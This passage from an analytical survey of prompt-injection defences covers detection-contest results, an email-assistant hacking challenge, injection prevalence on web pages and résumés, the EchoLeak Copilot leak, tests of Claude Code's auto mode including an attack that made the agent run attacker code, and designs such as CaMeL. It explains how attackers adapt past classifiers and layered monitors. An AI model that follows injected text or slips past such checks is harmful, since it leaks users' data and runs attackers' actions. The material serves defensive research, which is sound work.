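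The text classifier detected 60.4% of the same attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest it did poorly because real emails usually contain instructions, and many of the attacks looked like ordinary work messages.

The contest also shows how evading a classifier can weaken an attack. In the first phase, the defences flagged about 183,000 submissions and missed about 180,000. About 21,400 of the flagged submissions (11.7%) would have achieved the attacker's full goal if not blocked, while only about 3,000 of the missed ones (1.7%) achieved it. The defences therefore flagged about half of all submissions but about 88% of those that would have worked. Kale and Vishwanath found a similar pattern with fixed attacks, and in the contest it held against people who were trying to get past the classifier. The 88% is approximate because it includes parts of the contest that used spotlighting alone, with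 no detector.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. After that, no team beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers changed several things at once, so they can't say which change mattered most.

Dziemian and colleagues cite a broader finding by Nasr and others (2025) that attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often than fixed test sets suggest, even against defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

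### Six thousand emails and no leak

Irarrázaval (2026) reports a much better result for the defender in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, after inviting the public, on a website called hackmyclaw, to email an assistant named Fiu and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none got the secrets.

Fiu ran on the OpenClaw agent software with Claude Opus 4.6. The only added defence that Irarrázaval describes is a few lines of instructions telling Fiu never to reveal credentials, run code or send data elsewhere because of an email. The result is therefore evidence about the model and its instructions, and it can't show what a classifier would have added because no attacks succeeded.

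The exercise was also harder for attackers than many real situations. Fiu could reply to emails but was instructed not to, so attackers got little feedback. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. At first it read emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks in a batch made it treat the rest as suspicious. Irarrázaval later had it process each email separately, and thinks an exchange of 20 emails would be more dangerous than 20 single attempts.

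By the rule of three, zero successes in 6,000 independent attempts would put the success rate below 0.05%. But that limit would apply only to similar emails sent to the same assistant. Zhao and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw in the LivePI tests, and at least one of their 50 email attacks succeeded against every model they tested.

Newer models are also vulnerable. On *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The benchmark compares models, not classifiers, on business tasks. PromptArmor based the attacks on ones its staff had found in real use, so they may be harder to resist than those ordinary users of assistants like Fiu would meet.

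### How common injections are in real content

Injections seem to be very rare on ordinary web pages, so most alarms there would be false. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. The true number is probably higher, because their search could find only wording they already knew.

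Thousands of these injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems or to identify automated visitors, not to harm the user. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections, the models complied with the injections in at most 8% of trials. When the input kept more of the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

At eight attacks per million pages, a classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 1,300 false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.001%. To check that a classifier was that accurate, an operator would have to run it on roughly 400,000 harmless pages without a single false alarm. Blocking every flagged page would therefore be hard to justify for general browsing, although a quick second check of flagged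 pages could still be practical.

Harmless pages about prompt injection are particularly likely to cause false alarms. More than half of the phrases that Khodayari and colleagues matched were not injections, and many of these were in tutorials, documentation or news articles about the subject. Google scanned an archive of public web pages, which covers 2–3 billion pages a month according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, and also found many of its false detections in research papers and security articles. A classifier could therefore work well for most users but constantly interrupt someone using an agent to research computer security.

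Injections are much more common in résumés, where the writer has an obvious reason to influence the reader. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%, for containing text that software could read but people could not see. After checking samples by hand, they estimated that about 86% of the flags were correct.

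More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only extra material, such as a list of skills, and no instruction. According to the researchers' figures, only about seven résumés in 10,000 contained an explicit instruction to the screening system. This matters a lot for a text classifier, because extra skills look like any other part of a résumé.

The researchers tested three general detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden injections. The counts below follow from the rates they published.

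| Detector | Injected résumés flagged, of 100 | Harmless résumés flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard | 5 | 6 |
| Language model prompted to judge | 7 | 5 |
| Language model fine-tuned to detect injections | 87 | more than 9,000 |

About half of the alarms from the first two detectors were real, but these detectors missed 93 to 95 injections. The third detector found most of the injections because it flagged nearly everything.

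Zhang and colleagues built detectors that hireEZ now uses. The detectors look for differences between what a person sees on the page and what software extracts from it, so they don't have to recognise an attack's wording. The test can't show how much better they are, because the researchers chose the 100 injected résumés from those that both of their own detectors had flagged.

### EchoLeak: a leak despite a deployed classifier

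EchoLeak is an email attack that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that the attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injections from outside content, as well as several other protections.

The security group Aim Labs reported the weakness to Microsoft in January 2025, and the details became public that June (Willison, 2025). Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't need to do anything, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Field Effect found no evidence that anyone had used the weakness in a real attack, and the public vulnerability record reproduced by GCVE (2025) lists exploitation as "none".

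EchoLeak proves that a leak was possible in a widely used product that had a classifier. It can't show how often the classifier failed, because researchers publish the attacks that work, not the emails that the classifier stopped. The classifier also wasn't solely to blame, since the data could leave only because the later protections failed too.

### Auto mode: zero in 720, then ten in 15

Two outside tests of Claude Code's auto mode in the summer of 2026 seemed to contradict each other.

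Anthropic commissioned the first test from Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. The attacker's goals included stealing sensitive data and committing financial fraud. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

With the safeguards off, though, the average attack success rate for Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it means about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models and safeguards together did very well, but auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent, so the test gives little information about the classifiers.

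The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack success rate was 19.03% (137 successes) in Full Access mode and 5.83% (42 successes) with the automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 69%. The reviewer may not account for the whole reduction, since Full Access presumably also removes the usual limits on what Codex can reach. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer, which could change the result.

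Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, then ran them on the other models. No one in this test adapted the attacks to auto mode. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted to see more independent confirmation.

On 26 August, less than two weeks after auto mode became the default on most plans, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 running in that mode. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but the agent ran the attacker's code on the user's machine. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports success rates of 60–80% for three variants that Rehberger ran five times each. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* lists three, three and four successes, a total of ten in 15 runs.

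Both results can be right, because Trajectory Labs measured how often a prepared set of attacks worked, while Rehberger looked for an attack that worked and then repeated it. If the commissioned test had included Rehberger's three variants, with ten runs of each at the same success rate, the overall figure would have been about 2.7% instead of zero. The average depends on which attacks the tester includes, and a real attacker would keep using the ones that work.

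Rehberger's figure is no better as an estimate of everyday risk. It comes from only fifteen runs, all testing closely related attacks by one skilled person. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. He didn't publish a comparison with auto mode off, so it's unclear whether the classifier had any effect on the five runs that failed.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. By his account, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature with "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". The Next Web reports that Anthropic did not respond to The Register's request for comment and had not addressed the finding publicly since. In its launch announcement, Anthropic had also said that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

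Anthropic has also published data from real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their mode, and those who chose auto may have been doing safer work. The figures also cover harm from any cause, including an agent's own mistakes, so they don't give a rate of harm from prompt injection.

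Rehberger recommends running coding agents in a sandbox and controlling what they can send over the network. Those limits still apply if an attack gets past both the model and the classifier.

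## Arguments about what a probabilistic defence can guarantee

Classifiers lower an attacker's chance of success but do not bring it to zero. The protection they give depends on how many times the attacker can try and whether a second layer catches the attacks the first one misses.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects any other. A single attempt fails with a chance of 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with a chance of (1 − p)^k. In every other case, at least one succeeds:

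chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. A classifier that prevents 80% of successes lowers the chance per attempt to 0.2% and raises the number of attempts needed for even odds to about 346, about five times as many.

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark can be used to check this formula because it has results for both single attempts and series of attempts. Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 describes a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The attackers aimed to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or making payments. Anthropic tested its Claude models without added safeguards, so their results measure only the models' own resistance. Other companies' models ran on their public services,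 which may have included classifiers.

| Model | Reported ASR, 1 attempt | Formula, 15 attempts | Reported ASR, 15 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The formula gives too high a figure for all three models. Rounding could explain most of the gap for Opus 5, since a reported 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which gives 2.2% to 3.7%. Rounding can't explain the gap for Sol. The gap also grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an older Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

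The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt on Sol had a 14% chance of success in 22% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt would be 3.1%. After 15 attempts, the attacker would have broken about 90% of the weak scenarios and none of the others, or 19.7% overall, close to the reported 20.0%. Many later successes would add nothing to the total because they would come in scenarios that were already broken. Any mix of easy and hard scenarios lowers the total in this way if the attempts within each scenario are independent. An attacker who learned from each failure would tend to raise it.

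The low 15-attempt figure is therefore reassuring only for some operators. In this example, an agent resembling one of the 78 hard scenarios would be safe from these attacks, but one resembling a weak scenario would have a 90% chance of being successfully attacked within 15 attempts.

Anthropic's September card, which uses an enlarged benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, shows how uneven the risk can be. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer-use scenarios, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, for an average of 1.0%. The formula happens to fit this average well. Five of 7,124 runs succeeded, or 0.07% per attempt, which gives 1.0% over 15 attempts. When successes are this rare, few fall in a scenario the attacker has already broken.

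Opus 5's figures also rose on the enlarged benchmark, to 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% for 15. The model was the same, but the set of attacks had changed and Anthropic's misuse classifiers, with their fallbacks to other models, were now on. So p describes a particular system under particular attacks, and a real attacker can choose whichever attacks suit the target. The three versions of GPT-5.6 ranked differently in two sets of tests. Gray Swan's July attacks succeeded least often against Sol (20.0% within 15 attempts), then Terra (30.4%) and Luna (43.9%). OpenAI's own indirect-injection tests, reported by TechRepublic, reversed the order, with average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

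### Whether two layers fail independently

Suppose an input-level classifier misses 10% of attacks and an action classifier misses 20%. The share that gets past both is:

share missed by both = share the input classifier misses × share of those that the action classifier also misses

Suppose the input classifier misses 10% of attacks and the action classifier misses 20%. If the action classifier also misses 20% of the attacks that get past the input classifier, the two together miss 2% of all attacks. If it misses half of them, the combined figure is 5%. If it misses all of them, the figure is 10%, and the action classifier adds nothing. The figure could also be below 2% if each classifier is good at catching what the other misses.

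Anthropic says auto mode's two layers, the probes on incoming data and the classifier on outgoing actions, "fail independently". This is a reasonable description of the design, since the action classifier never reads the text that the probes check. But the layers' miss rates can be multiplied only if their failures are statistically independent, and the design doesn't guarantee that an attack which gets past the probes is no more likely than any other to get past the action classifier.

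One reason for doubt is that the same feature can help an attack get past both layers. If the injected request is close to what the user asked for, it may look like ordinary text to the probes and like an ordinary step to the action classifier. Another reason is that the agent writes the tool calls that the action classifier reads, so an injection that takes over the agent has a chance of getting past the classifier too. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge this, and make only the weaker claim that beating both layers is significantly harder than beating either alone.

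Two layers can also miss the same attacks because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of all attacks are blatant and each layer misses 5% of them, while the other half are subtle and each layer misses 45%. Each layer then misses 25% overall, so if their failures were independent, 6.3% of attacks would get past both. The actual figure would be 10.3%, nearly all of them subtle attacks, even if the layers failed independently within each half.

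Earlier results point both ways. The two checks in LlamaFirewall overlapped somewhat in what they missed, while Chauhan and Revankar's input filter and decoy detector complemented each other. Independence therefore has to be measured for each pair of layers. If it holds, then for the same set of attacks:

ASR with both ÷ ASR with neither = (ASR with probes only ÷ ASR with neither) × (ASR with action classifier only ÷ ASR with neither)

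For example, an attack success rate might be 30% with neither layer, 6% with only the probes and 3% with only the action classifier. If the layers missed attacks independently, the rate with both would be 0.6%. A measured rate of 2% would show that they tend to miss the same attacks.

Anthropic's browser test is poorly suited to showing whether the action classifier does worse on attacks that the probes miss, because almost no attacks survived auto mode. The stronger coding attacker from September would give a better test. With the probes on, about 1,460 of its 8,000 attempts against Opus 5 still succeeded. Researchers could run the action classifier on those attempts and on the ones that would have succeeded if the probes hadn't stopped them, then compare how often it catches each group. Ideally, the attacker would also train against both layers at once, since real attackers have reason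 to look for attacks that both miss.

### Is a small failure rate good enough?

Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web application security 95% is "very much a failing grade". The trifecta is the combination, in one agent, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Attackers of such an agent look for the 5% of attacks that get through and reuse them, so the average catch rate on past attacks is a poor guide to whether the next one will be caught.

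Part of the reply is that web developers can demand more because SQL injection has a complete fix and prompt injection does not. A probabilistic defence should then be compared with what users would otherwise do. Anthropic's engineers make this comparison for their action classifier, which misses 17% of overeager actions. They consider the classifier a substantial improvement for someone who would otherwise let the agent run with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

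Developers also reply, as Anthropic does in its system cards, that repeated attempts raise the attacker's risk of detection. The effect can be large. Suppose the defender notices each failed attempt with a chance of d, and shuts the attacker out on noticing one. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.2%, an attacker who keeps trying has a 2% chance of succeeding before being noticed when the defender notices one failure in ten. The chance rises to 17% when the defender notices one in 100, and to 100% when the defender notices none. A low p is therefore much more valuable when someone acts on the alarms. Auto mode acts on them within a session by handing over to the user after repeated blocks, or by ending the process if no user is present.

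This reply is weaker against an attacker who sends one email to each of a thousand inboxes, because no victim sees a pattern. If the thousand outcomes were independent, a 0.2% success rate would give an 86% chance of at least one success. If the emails were identical and the assistants similar, the outcomes would probably be correlated, so the attacker might compromise many assistants or none. A company that serves all thousand assistants could notice the campaign, but a business that runs its own assistant would have less evidence of it. An attacker can also practise on a product that anyone can install before attacking a real victim, as Rehberger's work on Claude Code suggests.

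Critics also question whether one model can guard another. In *Beyond guardrails* (2026), the software company Red Hat asks why an attacker who can trick the main model couldn't also trick the filter. A filter has to be fast, so developers tend to use a smaller model, which may fail to understand an injection that the main model can follow. A filter as capable as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares such filters to web application firewalls, which detect known attacks on websites but don't replace secure design.

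This objection applies most strongly to a classifier that reads the attacker's text. Auto mode's action classifier doesn't read that text, and a probe on the main model's own activations doesn't depend on a weaker model's understanding. But the action classifier may still miss an attack if the agent's tool calls look innocent, and an attacker may find text that doesn't trigger the probe.

Anthropic staff have sometimes claimed more than that layered defences make attacks harder. After the commissioned test of auto mode, one wrote in a post quoted by Willison that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Boris Cherny, also of Anthropic, more cautiously called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (Willison, 2026). The July evidence only partly supports Cherny's claim. Opus 5 did best on Gray Swan's benchmark, but in the coding and browser tests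 without safeguards, attacks succeeded less often against Sonnet 5. The stronger attacker used in September succeeded far more often against Opus 5 than against Sonnet 5.

### Whether prevention is impossible

Schneier is between the two camps. He thinks preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Developers may agree about the general case. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

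A Nonny Bunny, a reader of Schneier's post, disputed the claim that nobody can prevent prompt injection, arguing that the paper behind it concerns jailbreaks and doesn't prove the claim. The reader thought that models that read everything as one stream of text may always be possible to confuse, but that other architectures seem possible.

Researchers are working on architectures that represent data differently from instructions. Red Hat describes one called ASIDE, which applies a fixed rotation to the vectors that represent data tokens. The application decides which text counts as data, and the model needs some extra training to use the distinction. Red Hat calls the technique promising but not yet perfect. The model could still follow an instruction inside text marked as data.

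Another reader, Clive Robinson, defended the impossibility claim with an argument from cryptography. Two parties who share information that an observer lacks can always hide a message from the observer. By this argument, no filter at a model's input or output can recognise every injection. It fits a small filter guarding a more capable model, which may understand things the filter doesn't. But it doesn't rule out a system that limits what untrusted text can cause, because such a system doesn't have to recognise injections.

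### Fixed limits on what an agent may do

Willison favours limits of this kind. He cites a paper on design patterns for agents, which argues that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Red Hat reports a rule from Tim Kellogg that allows an agent at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send data out. An email assistant that reads a private inbox, opens messages from strangers and creates calendar events has all three, so it would have to give one up.

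CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is designed to let an agent keep all three abilities while preventing untrusted text from choosing its actions. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models with different privileges.

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that opens the message, gets a summary and shows it to the user.
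2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and opens the email.
3. A quarantined model with no access to tools reads the email and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter labels the summary with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, policies written as ordinary code check the labels on the call's inputs and allow or deny it.

The program contains no step that creates a calendar event, so the line about Pancake day can't add one, however the attacker words it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that only trusted information determines which sequences of tool calls are possible. Untrusted text can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs.

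The injected line could still distort the summary. If the user had asked the assistant to forward the summary to an address given in the email, the attacker might change the address. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent that, because sending a message was already part of the program. A policy has to prevent it, for example by blocking messages that contain private data if the recipient doesn't have permission to read it.

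CaMeL gave strong protection in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, who adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. When every agent used CaMeL, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. With GPT-4.1, the easiest model to attack, it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. The researchers used no policies, so these results come from control-flow integrity alone.

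### What fixed limits cost, and where they fail

Fixed limits make agents less useful. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on a separate benchmark of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests it may shrink as models improve.

Much of the difficulty with CaMeL comes from having to plan before reading. An ordinary agent can open a file, see how it is organised and decide what to do next. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for a file it will never see, so the researchers had to add descriptions of what every tool returns. A request such as "do what the supplier asks" is even harder, because the right steps depend on the untrusted text.

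This may explain why estimates of CaMeL's effect on task performance vary so much. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as keeping task performance comparable on AgentDojo while stopping nearly all attacks. In Zhang, Bertran and colleagues' tests, where the agent had to make decisions based on what it read, the agent completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL.

Red Hat describes a less general alternative, in which an unprivileged agent converts untrusted text into a few approved types of data before a privileged agent uses it. An attacker can't pass on free-form instructions, but the privileged agent may fail at tasks that need the discarded context. Developers also have to tailor the design to each application.

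CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically extend to a system of several agents that each use it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three such agents, and an injection still made it email job applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinating agent had put untrusted text into its instructions to another agent, which treated those instructions as coming from its user. All the successful attacks that remained in their benchmark had this cause. They fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. No attack then succeeded on any of the five models, but the fix lowered scores on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

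Someone also has to write the policies. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (*CaMeLoT*, 2026) point out that CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, so its policies can't naturally express a rule about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to resolve or escalate every security incident before it finishes. Their extension checks the privileged model's program against such rules before any tool runs. It can reject safe programs because it has to account for every possible path through a loop.

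An operator can use fixed limits for some of an agent's actions and classifiers for others. A fixed rule could let the email assistant pay only recipients that the user has named. This would barely reduce the assistant's usefulness, and the rule would hold however many times an attacker tried. Creating a calendar event is easy to undo, so a classifier with a small failure rate may be enough. The hard cases are actions that are difficult to reverse and impossible to specify in advance, such as deciding how much to refund a customer after reading their evidence.
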